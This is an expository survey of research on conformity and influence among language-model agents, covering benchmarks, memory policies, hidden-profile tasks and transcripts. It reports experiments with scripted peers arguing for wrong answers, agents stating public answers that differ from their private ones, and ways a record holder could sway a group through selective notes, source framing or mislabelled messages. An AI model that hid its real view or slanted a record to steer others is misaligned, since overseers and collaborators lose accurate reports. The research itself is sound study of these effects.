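With language-model agents, unlike with real committees, a researcher can choose the record holder at random, rerun the same meeting hundreds of times and script what the other agents say. Researchers have mostly used this control to study conformity, in which an agent shifts its stated answer towards others' answers. Their experiments show what makes one agent's message change another's answer, and therefore whether holding a record would help an agent influence the others.

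### A history of being right or wrong

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark for conformity. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which require reasoning. The agent under test answers each question alone, and then again after six scripted peers have all given the same answer. In the Wrong Guidance condition, the peers are wrong and the agent has not interacted with them before.

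Two other conditions add earlier discussions to the prompt. In the Trust condition, the peers answered correctly in those discussions but are wrong about the current question. In the Doubt condition, they were wrong earlier but are right about the current question. The earlier answers aren't marked as right or wrong, so the agent has to judge them itself. It receives this history as text in its prompt, just as it would receive stored notes.

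The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly alone but got wrong in the group:

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 40 | 28 | 66 |
| Llama3-70B | 15 | 44 | 70 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10 | 15 | 43 |
| Qwen2-72B | 29 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 38 | 27 |
| Average | 24 | 31 | 47 |

The Doubt column is the strangest, because these agents had found the right answer alone and six peers now agreed with them, yet on average they abandoned it almost half the time. A single earlier discussion produced most of the effect. Llama3-70B went wrong on 62% of these questions after one discussion in which its peers were mistaken, and on 70% after five. However, the baseline agent answers alone, with no history in its prompt, so some of the errors may come from reading a long run of wrong answers and not from distrust of its peers.

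These models are all old now, but the result suggests how a record holder could influence a group without arguing for anything. If only Ana can look up who was right at earlier meetings, she can read out Ben's mistakes and leave out her own.

### Numbers, arguments and labels

In many systems, one agent consults several others and then decides alone. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave such an agent the opinions of five peers, some of them secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models' accuracy held up with one or two misleading peers but collapsed with three. When all five peers were misleading, Gemma3 12B answered correctly less than 10% of the time.

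The researchers then varied whether a stronger or weaker model wrote the misleading peers' arguments, without giving the peers titles or credentials. Stronger models misled the deciding agent more. Longer arguments also misled it more, even from a single peer. When the peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on social-stereotype questions whose text contained the answer. Length made little difference on versions of these questions that left the answer open.

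An agent with a transcript could write three detailed paragraphs where its colleagues could manage only one sentence, so it might gain influence even when the details were irrelevant. But the long arguments in Ko and colleagues' study were invented to support wrong answers. A transcript would also supply true details, and the group should give those some weight.

Arbitrary group labels also affect how often models yield to their peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, each facing seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.4% when the prompt said that the model and its peers all belonged to "Group Blue", and 4.2% when it put the peers in "Group Green".

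The same study tested whether models conformed less to the majority when one peer gave the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments on people in the 1950s, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The models hardly responded to an ally from the majority's own group. When the majority came from the model's group and the ally from the other one, conformity rose to 21.4%, averaged over three kinds of grouping.

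This is discouraging for a lone record holder with the right answer. A special label, such as "archivist", would make it worse if the other agents treated the record holder as an outsider, although nobody has tested that label. Reasoning before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled majority and removed most of the effects of group labels, so the risk is greatest when agents answer immediately.

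### Text that looks like a record

An agent may not need a speaker at all in order to change its answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open-weight models a question, inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and asked again. They changed only the apparent source of the lines:

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers that became wrong |
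|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer, attributed to numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer with no source | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer in a corrupted log | 67.7% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |
| The wrong answer in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

An unattributed assertion was more persuasive than the same assertion attributed to six people. Presenting it as something the model had retrieved from a reference made it about as persuasive as attributing it to a panel of experts. So an agent that can present its claims as quotations from the record may gain more influence than it would from a title. The corrupted log was no more persuasive than text with no source, which suggests that the text has to look like reliable evidence, not just like a file.

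Hu and Qu also compared repeating one wrong answer several times with attributing the same answer to several differently named speakers. Repetition was sometimes more persuasive. So agents, like people, may count a remark twice if a record holder quotes it from both the transcript and a summary.

All this pressure came from text asserting an answer. In a real debate, peers also give reasons. Batra and colleagues measured the effects of the answer and the reasoning separately by deleting one or the other from peers' messages. In Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect. This is somewhat reassuring, because what a peer argues still matters. But a record also gives its holder more material for arguments, good or bad.

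### A majority against one record holder

Batra and colleagues found that when three agents started out split two to one and later became unanimous, they settled on the majority's initial answer in 73 to 83% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this is reasonable, since an answer that two agents reach independently is more likely to be right. But groups also ended up unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than in a control where agents reconsidered alone.

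Once the agents have copied one another, their agreement is also worth less as evidence. The study estimates how many independent voters three agents are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. It is 0 if they are right and wrong independently, in which case they count as three voters, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together, in which case they count as one. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. A transcript showing three agents in agreement is therefore hardly better evidence than one agent's opinion.

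Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains how a group can turn a slight preference into a consensus. The explanation uses a model from physics that originally described magnets. Let $m$ be the balance of opinion between two options, from −1 when everyone chooses the second to +1 when everyone chooses the first. After each round,

$$m(t+1) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{J\,m(t)+h}{T}\right)$$

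where $J$ is the strength of conformity, $h$ is each agent's own lean towards the first option, and $T$ is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a language model's choice of words more or less random. The group tips into consensus when $J/T$ exceeds 1. Take a lean so slight that an agent on its own would choose the first option 52.5% of the time ($h = 0.05$, $T = 1$). With $J = 0.5$, 55% of the group ends up choosing it. With $J = 1.5$, 94% does.

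Okawa's experiments showed a similar pattern. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose share portfolios, exchanged them and then revised them. At temperatures below 0.5, a modest initial preference for American shares became a consensus within a round or two, and the portfolios earned less. In small groups, the change is more gradual than the equation implies, and mixing different kinds of agents makes it even more gradual.

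The same equation gives a rough idea of how a lone record holder would fare. Suppose Ana joins nine colleagues who have no lean of their own and listen equally to everybody. She has the record and never changes her mind. The table shows the share of her colleagues who eventually agree with her:

| Conformity ($J/T$) | Colleagues start evenly split | Three quarters start against Ana |
|---|---|---|
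| 0.5 | 55% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 93% |
| 3 | over 99% | 1% |

Ana has little effect in a group that hardly conforms. Moderate conformity works in her favour, because the colleagues she persuades help to persuade the rest. But if most of them start against her, this is slow, and only 31% are on her side after three rounds, a common length for a debate. When conformity is very strong, the side that leads early wins over almost everyone, so Ana decides the outcome if the group is undecided and loses if it has already decided against her.

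This calculation ignores chance, which matters in a group of ten, and assumes that Ana never wavers. But it fits the experiments, in which a lone misleading peer had little effect on agents with other peers to rely on, while three together had a large effect. A record holder probably has the best chance of influencing the decision by speaking before a majority forms.

### Seeing one's own earlier answer

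In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, members gain influence by holding to their positions, and a record might help its holder do that by showing them their own earlier answer. Ni and Zou (2026) in effect tested this in *Silent Dissent*, although it was not their main interest.

The agents completed statements that required two steps of reasoning, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The agent had to work out that the country is Spain and then answer Madrid, but nobody in the discussion mentioned Spain. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all said Rome, and a moderator asked it to complete the statement again. The prompt for this second attempt either still contained the agent's first answer or had "(answer submitted)" in its place.

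| Model | Gave in with its own answer visible | Gave in with it hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

Qwen3.5-4B almost always gave in unless it could see one line of its own history, in which case it almost always held out. If four such agents met and only one could see what it had said before, that agent would probably keep its answer while the others gave theirs up, even if it had no better evidence. This is an extrapolation, because Ni and Zou tested one agent at a time against a script, and Llama showed the opposite effect. Still, the Qwen result is the most direct evidence that access to a record can change how readily an agent gives up its answer.

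Batra and colleagues found that text carries more weight when the prompt attributes it to the reader, which may help explain this. The finding also suggests a danger, because if the software mislabelled Ana's words as Ben's own earlier opinion, Ben would probably defend them.

Ni and Zou mainly asked whether agents that give in have really changed their minds. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words that activity is likely to lead to. Just before an agent said Rome, they checked whether Spain was among the top 100 words, and did the same for an unrelated country. They found that agents were still working out the right country while giving the wrong capital. When the agent's earlier answer was visible, Spain appeared more often than the unrelated country by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, about 23 in the larger Qwen model and in Gemma, and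 only 3 in Llama. When the earlier answer was hidden, the difference was 25 to 43 points in all four models.

That does not prove that they still believed the answer was Madrid. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the original country, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its first answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated country. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model and absent in Gemma and Llama. Counting these hidden opinions as votes would not help either, because in the first round of open debate they were no more accurate than the stated ones.

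This is a problem for a group that keeps records, because the transcript would show unanimous agreement on Rome. An agent reading it at the next meeting would see no sign that anyone had doubts, just as the National Security Council's minutes gave later readers no sign of the case for stopping the East German ship.

### Remembering whom to trust

Memory can also help agents resist a mistaken majority, if it records how earlier debates turned out. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, gave every agent in a three-agent debate a store of past debates, with each agent's answers and whether they were correct. Before answering, an agent retrieves a few similar cases. When most of the group agrees, the software selects varied cases, because the majority may be repeating an old mistake.

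The agent also uses these cases to judge its peers. For each peer it calculates

$$c = \frac{\sum_k s_k z_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

where $s_k$ is the similarity between what the peer says now and what it said in past case $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if it was right then and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the peer was right in the first and third cases. Then $c$ is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, which is high enough for the software to mark the peer's message "high confidence".

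The benefit was greatest on questions where the majority started out wrong. On economics questions of this kind, Qwen2.5-7B agents ended with the right answer 29% of the time, against 18% in ordinary debate. The marks seem to account for part of this gain. On engineering questions, correct agents switched to a wrong answer 26% of the time with the marks and 41% without them. Across all questions the gains were smaller, and for the stronger Qwen3-8B, removing the retrieved cases from the prompt made no real difference.

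Every agent here has its own store, so no single agent holds the group's record. But anyone who could edit the stores could decide which agents get the mark of confidence. Jin and colleagues warn that a store full of mistaken debates could strengthen a wrong consensus, and they recommend checking the store before relying on it for anything important.

Memory can also direct attention towards members with better evidence, even if nobody knows which members have it. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, gave six agents one passage each. Only two of the passages helped to answer the question, and they always went to the same two agents. In each round, a program chose which peer's answer each agent would read, based on how well earlier choices had turned out.

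After forty questions, some groups kept these scores for the next forty and others started afresh. In groups that kept them, agents more often read answers from other members who had useful evidence, by 4.9 percentage points with one model and 4.1 with another. Those members deserved the extra influence, but it did not detectably improve the groups' answers. An agent can read good information without being persuaded by it. Chu and colleagues also moved the useful passages to different agents, which should have made the old scores misleading, but the results were too imprecise to show whether it did.

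### One agent with something extra to read

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of a record holder. Three copies of a model debated a question, and in one version only one of them received a short, false passage about it. That agent was not told that the passage was false and had no instructions to mislead anyone. The others were not told that it had received anything.

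The agent with the passage won over more of the group than agents without one did, mainly because it disagreed with its peers more often. It disagreed with a given peer in 50 to 93% of cases, compared with 7 to 39% for agents without a passage. Peers that disagreed with it were no more likely to switch to its answer than to that of any other agent they disagreed with.

Speaking order also mattered. The group adopted the agent's answer in 24 to 62% of cases when the agent spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. In debates that ended by consensus, the last speaker's answer counted as the group's, so speaking last itself gave the agent power over the outcome. Ana would have the same power if her committee let her end each discussion by reading out what it had decided.

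Becker and colleagues also tested true passages. On a test of common sense, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25 to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. On factual questions the gap was smaller, and for one model it disappeared. So these groups distinguished between good and bad private information, but imperfectly. But independent votes would sometimes have been safer. On moral questions, a debate with one misinformed agent was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote among three agents that never communicated, one of which had read the same passage.

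For Ana's committee, this experiment covers only the advantage of reading something the others can't. The passage was not a record of anything the group had discussed, so the other agents had no memories to check it against. They also didn't know about the passage, so they had no reason to defer to the agent that had read it.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to give one agent the transcript or persistent memory of a group's earlier discussion and withhold it from the rest. Studies of memory usually change it for everyone at once. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) had 100 agents play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperation fell from 90% when no agent remembered past rounds to 8% when all agents remembered three. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) likewise sets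 one memory limit for all the agents in a game about agreeing on names. Ko and colleagues say they did not test memory.

Other studies examine how memory affects the agent that has it. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) gives an agent a summary of an earlier group discussion in place of the original, to see whether a false belief lasts. In *Ella* (2025), simulated characters with long-term memory persuaded more of their neighbours to come to a party than characters without it, who forgot the details within hours. But remembering an invitation is a much simpler advantage than being the only member who can say what the group discussed last week.

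The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Four copies of a model discuss a hidden-profile task, and each states a preference. The software then clears their memories and starts a second meeting, at which they must decide. Researchers choose one agent at random and compare five conditions:

| Who has the transcript at the second meeting | What the others believe | What the condition would show |
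|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody has it | How often the chosen agent gets its way anyway |
| The chosen agent | Nobody has it | The effect of being able to read it |
| The chosen agent | The chosen agent has it | The effect of reading it and being known to have it |
| Nobody, but the chosen agent has an unrelated transcript | The chosen agent has it | The effect of reputation alone |
| Everyone | Everyone has it | What the group does when all can see the evidence |

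The main measure would be how often the group's decision matches the preference the chosen agent stated at the first meeting. If this happens more often in the fourth condition than in the first, the agent's influence is outsized, because it has no relevant evidence. The third condition is harder to interpret, since the group may be right to follow an agent that has the transcript. In that condition, the researchers could check whether the group moves towards the agent's first preference even when the transcript supports a different option.

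The last condition is only a rough standard for what the evidence warrants. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) reports that discussion adds little when all agents have the same evidence, so giving everyone the transcript might also change how useful discussion is.

The speaking order should be random, given what Becker and colleagues found. At least at first, the transcript should also omit attribution tags, which show who stated each fact. With these tags, it would be hard to separate the record holder's influence from the reputations of the agents the holder quotes. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) points out that those agents need not be the ones who originally held the facts.

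About 175 meetings per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in how often the chosen agent gets its way. Becker and colleagues' three-agent debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, so the experiment would be cheap. Repeating it with one, two and three of the other agents initially opposed to the chosen agent would show how large a majority an agent with the transcript can overcome.

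## Language-model groups: what the record keeps and how it is read

Suppose a head teacher who attended neither meeting makes the final decision about the roof after reading only Ana's notes. Ana then influences the decision through what she writes down, whether she means to or not. Similarly, in many systems of AI agents, several agents discuss a question, software shortens the discussion, and another agent decides from the shortened version. Experiments on these systems vary what the record contains, not who holds it, so they tell us more about the influence of writing a record than about the influence of being the only member who can read it.

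### Facts that nobody mentions

A record can keep only what the agents say. Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, to find out whether groups of language models pool what they know. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. West City lies across a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, and North Hill up a driveway. All four agents know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town has shelter and volunteers, while North Hill has only a school without privacy. Each agent also has one private fact:

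- the river is just below the bridge
- a dam upstream is about to release water
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel
- a massive fire has blocked the truck

North Hill is the right answer, but the agents can work this out only by combining the fact about the river with the one about the dam, and the fact about the truck with the one about the fire. Notes that included only one fact from each pair would be nearly useless.

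Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussing tasks like this, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. GPT-4.1 did better than people when given all the facts (73% against 60%), but worse after a discussion in which the facts were divided among the group (23% against 39%). Discussion helped larger groups of agents less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven.

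The researchers then added a "secretary" agent to 18 of the tasks to summarise everything disclosed so far after each round. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 71%. When the researchers instead made every agent state all its facts in its first message, the two models reached 93% and 98%. The summaries helped, much more with Gemini than with GPT-4.1, but they could not make up for facts that nobody had mentioned. Other researchers have built controllers that steer the discussion itself, as in *Consilience* (2026).

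### Choosing which facts to keep

In HiddenBench the private facts are always the useful ones, so a memory policy that favours rare facts is bound to look good. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 91% of the time with notes containing only the private facts, 35% with no notes, and 6% with notes containing only the shared facts.

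They therefore made a new benchmark, CrossProfile, in which rare facts can also mislead. It has 60 decisions, each with four agents, three options and 12 facts. Five facts support the right option, three are "decoys" that favour a rival, and four are irrelevant. For each of these three kinds, either all four agents know every fact or only one agent knows each fact, which gives eight versions of every decision. The wording of the facts is the same in all eight. The discussion follows a script in which the agents state everything they know. A memory policy then cuts the discussion to a fixed length, and a separate decider, running on the same model, sees only the task and what the policy kept.

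One of the decisions is a hospital's choice of scanner supplier. Price, electrical safety and repairs count equally, and eight of the facts bear on them:

| | Facts that favour Ostrava | Facts that favour Hallum |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Ostrava bid about 8% less than the others. Hallum's invoices rose 11% after the first year. | |
| Electrical safety | Ostrava passed every leakage test in its last audit. | Hallum has passed every inspection. Ostrava failed a test on one batch under an earlier contract. |
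| Repairs | Ostrava's engineers reach any ward within four hours. Hallum took nine days to answer urgent callouts last year. | Hallum's engineers reached 90% of callouts within two hours last year. |

A supplier's score is the number of facts in its favour minus the number against it. Irrelevant facts, such as a burst pipe that flooded Ostrava's headquarters, don't count. Ostrava scores 2, and Hallum and the third bidder each score 0, so Ostrava is the right answer.

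Each fact cut from the Ostrava column to shorten the notes reduces Ostrava's lead over Hallum by one point, so cutting any two leaves the suppliers level. If the notes leave out the nine-day wait, the higher invoices and the leakage audit, Hallum wins by 2 points to 1, although every line in the notes is true. A careful buyer would also ask how Hallum could take nine days to answer urgent callouts in a year when its engineers reached most callouts within two hours. Someone whose notes contained only one of those two facts would not know to ask.

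The researchers compared several memory policies. "Rarest first" keeps the facts the fewest agents stated, and "relevance first" starts with those the model judges relevant to the criteria. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly when the notes were limited to about 60% of full length. In the first two columns, the irrelevant facts are private.

| What the notes keep | Useful facts private, decoys shared | Useful facts shared, decoys private | Average of all eight versions |
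|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest facts first | 97% | 22% | 64% |
| Earliest-mentioned facts first | 26% | 96% | 61% |
| Relevant facts first | 74% | 67% | 73% |
| Facts chosen at random | 54% | 76% | 65% |
| A summary by the model | 56% | 91% | 72% |
| All 12 facts, at full length | 54% | 91% | 73% |

Keeping the rarest facts worked almost perfectly when those facts were useful and very badly when they were decoys. On average, it was no better than choosing at random. Nobody knows in advance which facts are misleading, so a policy of protecting rare facts may help or hurt.

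Keeping the relevant facts was safer, but in the first column, which is the classic hidden profile, it lost 22 points to rarest-first because decoys are relevant too. A hospital should obviously consider Hallum's safety record, for example. Keeping only the facts that support the right answer would require knowing that answer already. Even when the researchers labelled every fact's relevance correctly, the policy lost 23 points with Qwen and 31 with Llama-3.1-8B.

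The balance of evidence in the notes predicted the decision. Qwen chose the right option 14% of the time when the facts left in the notes put it two points behind, 76% when they put it two points ahead, and 96% when they put it four or more points ahead. Llama's figures were almost identical. Once the researchers accounted for this balance, the policy that had selected the facts made no detectable difference.

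That is mostly to the decider's credit, since a reader should follow the evidence, but it also means that someone who chooses the facts can come close to choosing the outcome. The benchmark may overstate how easy this is because it counts every fact equally. In a real choice, one leaking roof might outweigh several minor merits, and selecting minor facts would not hide it.

### How many names are on a fact

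In the last row of the table, the decider was right 54% of the time when the useful facts were private and 91% when they were shared, even though it had all 12 facts in both cases. Each line of the notes began with a tag listing the agents who had stated the fact, and deciders gave more weight to facts with more names. Imel and colleagues compare this to the common-knowledge effect in human groups, in which a fact carries more weight if more members knew it before the discussion.

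In the classic hidden profile, removing the name tags raised accuracy by 13 points for Llama, 14 for Qwen and 24 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (from 73% to 97%). Shuffling the tags among the facts while keeping the lines in the same order helped the two smaller models almost as much, so the names were responsible rather than the order of the lines.

However, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points when the useful facts were shared and the decoys were private. In CrossProfile, the additional names added no evidence because the researchers had given all four agents the same sentence. But a tag looks the same when several agents have found a fact independently. If three members of Ana's committee heard from the same salesman that the cheapest bidder never gets complaints, minutes with three names beside the claim would make it look well confirmed.

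*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports a similar problem with news stories. The model phi4 accepted a claim 21% of the time when it saw one report of it. This rose to 62% with three copies from the same outlet and to 90% with three copies from different outlets. Copies did not sway Gemini Pro, but it rejected every claim, including true ones, when a note was added saying that the reports had a single source. It had accepted 64% of claims that came with one unlabelled report. Labelling the source of evidence can therefore cause a new error if the reader takes the label as a warning.

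Exact repetition may be less of a problem than repetition under different names. Most models discount exact repetition heavily, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). But *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which splitting or merging records changed how much weight the same content carried.

### When a transcript is worse than no notes

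The CrossProfile discussions were scripted so that every fact came out. Imel and colleagues also let agents talk freely about the HiddenBench tasks, then compared the group's vote with the choices of deciders who had read different things:

| Correct choices | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's majority vote | 24% | 32% | 25% |
| A decider with the full transcript | 22% | 34% | 26% |
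| A decider with no notes | 34% | 37% | 36% |
| A decider with every fact | 70% | 62% | 90% |

With no notes, the deciders did about as well as random guessing among three options. The full transcript made them worse, although the difference for Llama is small enough to be due to chance. The agents had mostly discussed the shared facts, which pointed to the wrong option. No memory policy did detectably better than another, because the discussions contained little worth keeping.

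A text search found only 0 to 2.4% of the private facts stated in full, depending on the model. The agents probably revealed somewhat more, because the search would have missed many paraphrases and the prompt told agents to keep each reply to one or two sentences. But if they had revealed much more, deciders with the transcript should have done better.

This limits what any record holder can contribute. If nobody mentioned the warranty last week, Ana's transcript can't help the committee with it.

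Better discussions made the record useful again for one model. Imel and colleagues told agents to state their evidence first and hold back their recommendation. With this instruction, a Llama decider with the full transcript was right 59% of the time, up from 31%, while Qwen showed no detectable change. The choice of notes then also mattered for Llama, which was right 57% of the time with the rarest claims and 23% with the earliest ones. Before the instruction, it was right 29% of the time with either.

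Two of these models are small and old, and none is among the strongest available. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest, was used in only half of the scripted decisions. With all 12 facts in the notes, it did 7 points better when the useful ones were shared. The difference for Qwen was 18 points on the same decisions. Stronger models may therefore be less influenced by a list of names, but the comparison covers only four models.

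Newer models still leave useful facts out of group discussions. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on hidden profiles. Models that reason before answering tended to share evidence for their own answer and leave out evidence against it. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, more often shared enough facts for the group to find the answer, but it was worse at using them.

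The agents sometimes hid their opinions as well. Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for a public answer and, separately, for one that nobody else would see. Some agents that disagreed with the majority in private agreed with it in public. A simple model shows when this stops a group from recovering. Suppose that almost everyone is wrong and a few agents privately have the right answer. In each round, the number who have it is multiplied by

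$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

The withholding rate $c$ is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. When it does, it adopts that answer in private with probability $a$. The last quantity, $\gamma$, measures how strongly openly stated disagreement moves agents towards the truth. The right answer spreads if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which happens when $c$ is below

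$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the threshold is 55%. The correct minority grows by 27% a round if agents withhold 30% of their disagreement, and shrinks by 28% a round if they withhold 80%.

On three of four sets of tasks, discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rate was above its threshold, as the model predicts. The fourth set showed no clear pattern. The model tracks answers but not facts, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start, which happened when hidden clues were revealed.

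Withholding objections also hides doubts from anyone who later reads the transcript. At a withholding rate of 80%, the transcript contains one in five of the objections that agents had in private.

### False beliefs that outlast the conversation

A record can also carry a mistake into later conversations. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues tested this with 13 models and 4,838 multiple-choice questions. They named their subject after the "Mandela effect", many people's false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

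Each agent first answered the questions alone. It then read a conversation in which other agents agreed on a wrong answer and made up evidence for it, and answered again. To see whether the false belief lasted, the researchers had the conversation condensed into a short summary of its conclusions, later gave the agent only this summary, and asked once more. Any false belief that remained must have come from the summary.

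The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong when the other agents had no special roles:

| Model | Straight after the conversation | Later, with only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 53% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62% | 85% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the general decline to memory decay, by analogy with people. A simpler explanation is that a summary omits much of the invented detail that made the claim convincing. But Llama3.1-8B relied more on the summary than on the conversation, perhaps because a bare conclusion contains no weak argument to notice. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5's 3% suggests that newer ones may be mostly unaffected by a false summary when they can already answer correctly. Errors in a committee's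 notes are harder to catch, since a reader who was not at the meeting usually has nothing to compare the notes with.

Making agents suspicious is only a partial remedy. When the researchers told GPT-4o to start from its own knowledge and justify any change of mind, the share of correct answers it gave up straight after the conversation fell from 46% to 18%. Llama3.1-8B, which they trained on examples of agents resisting a group, resisted so thoroughly that it abandoned 38.5% of its own correct answers when the group *agreed* with them. Adding examples of agents accepting good advice reduced this to 1.1%.

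Notes can also go wrong without anyone misleading the agent. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents condensed their experience of earlier tasks into notes and kept revising them. Their performance improved briefly or levelled off, then declined, in some cases below that of the same agents without memory. One cause was that agents drew general lessons from experiences that had little in common. These were single agents' notes on their own work, but a group that keeps rewriting its minutes could make the same mistake.

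### Months of conversation among many people

The discussions so far lasted a few rounds, but an AI agent in a workplace chat may have to remember months of conversation among dozens of people. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) simulated such chats in four industries, with 30,000 messages in each. They asked 745 questions about the chats, each on behalf of a particular member, because the answer can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" means a piece of text to someone working on language models but a login credential to a system designer.

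Five memory systems turned the messages into notes or other structured records, and GPT-5 answered from what they had stored. The best system scored 46%. Plain keyword search of the unaltered messages scored 43%, better than the other four systems. On questions about decisions that had changed, one system, Mem0, scored only 5% because it stored new statements alongside the obsolete ones. Yang and colleagues explain that these systems were designed for one user talking to one assistant. They break a conversation into separate facts, and so lose the record of who said what and in reply to whom.

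The low scores are partly deliberate, because the researchers kept only questions that another AI agent had failed to answer by searching the messages. They also used a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the stored notes, and a better model might have closed some of the gap with keyword search. But many real systems also use cheap models, because summarising every message with an expensive one costs a lot.

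These results seem to contradict CrossProfile, where knowing who had said what made decisions worse, but the names serve different purposes. An agent needs names to know which deadline Ben asked for, or whether the person who approved a purchase had the authority to do so. Names mislead a reader who counts each one as an independent witness.

How much a model loses by reading notes instead of the full record depends on the model. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of chat on five company projects, with about a million tokens per project. Gemini 3 Flash answered 73% of questions correctly with a project's whole history, but only 52 to 59% with one of four memory systems. GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model, scored 37% with the whole history and 34 to 43% with the memory systems, which removed the need to search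 through a million tokens.

A strong model scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher with the full record than with extracts from it. That gives a rough idea of the advantage Ana would have over colleagues who had only the minutes, though a ninety-minute meeting is far easier to summarise than a year of chat. Even with the whole history, Gemini scored only 27% on questions that required connecting messages from different people and groups, compared with 88% when the researchers gave it the right messages. Like the jurors who received a full transcript, it had the evidence but could not always find it.

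The newest method, presented by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) in *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory*, stores the original messages without rewriting them and organises them only when someone asks a question. The software finds messages that match the question, searches the surrounding discussion for other relevant messages, and marks which of them update or explain earlier messages. With GPT-5.5 as the reader, it scored 63% on Yang and colleagues' questions and 79% on Hu and colleagues', more than any other memory system in the comparison.

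In one of their tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the same 48 messages for each question, either as a chronological list or with marks showing how the messages were related. It scored 48% with the list and 56% with the marks. So even someone who kept every message could influence readers by marking some messages as replacing others. If Ana labelled an early proposal as the committee's final decision, a colleague with the complete record might still believe the label.

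## AI as record-keeper for people and for other agents

Suppose Ana's committee lets an AI model follow its discussion, keep the notes and bring them up when they seem useful. The model selects what to repeat and when, even though it lacks the most obvious reasons to slant a record, such as a preference for one roofer or a boss on the committee. Members may also take its summaries as neutral.

### A facilitator that keeps score

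In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested a model in this role on 138 groups of three people, who discussed a hidden-profile task by text chat. Each group had to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. The candidates were rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, and the right choice was the candidate rated exceptional on the most attributes. Everyone saw four attributes, and each member saw two more that the others did not. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, while B and C had three each. But based on what they could see at the start, one member should have preferred A, another B and the third C.

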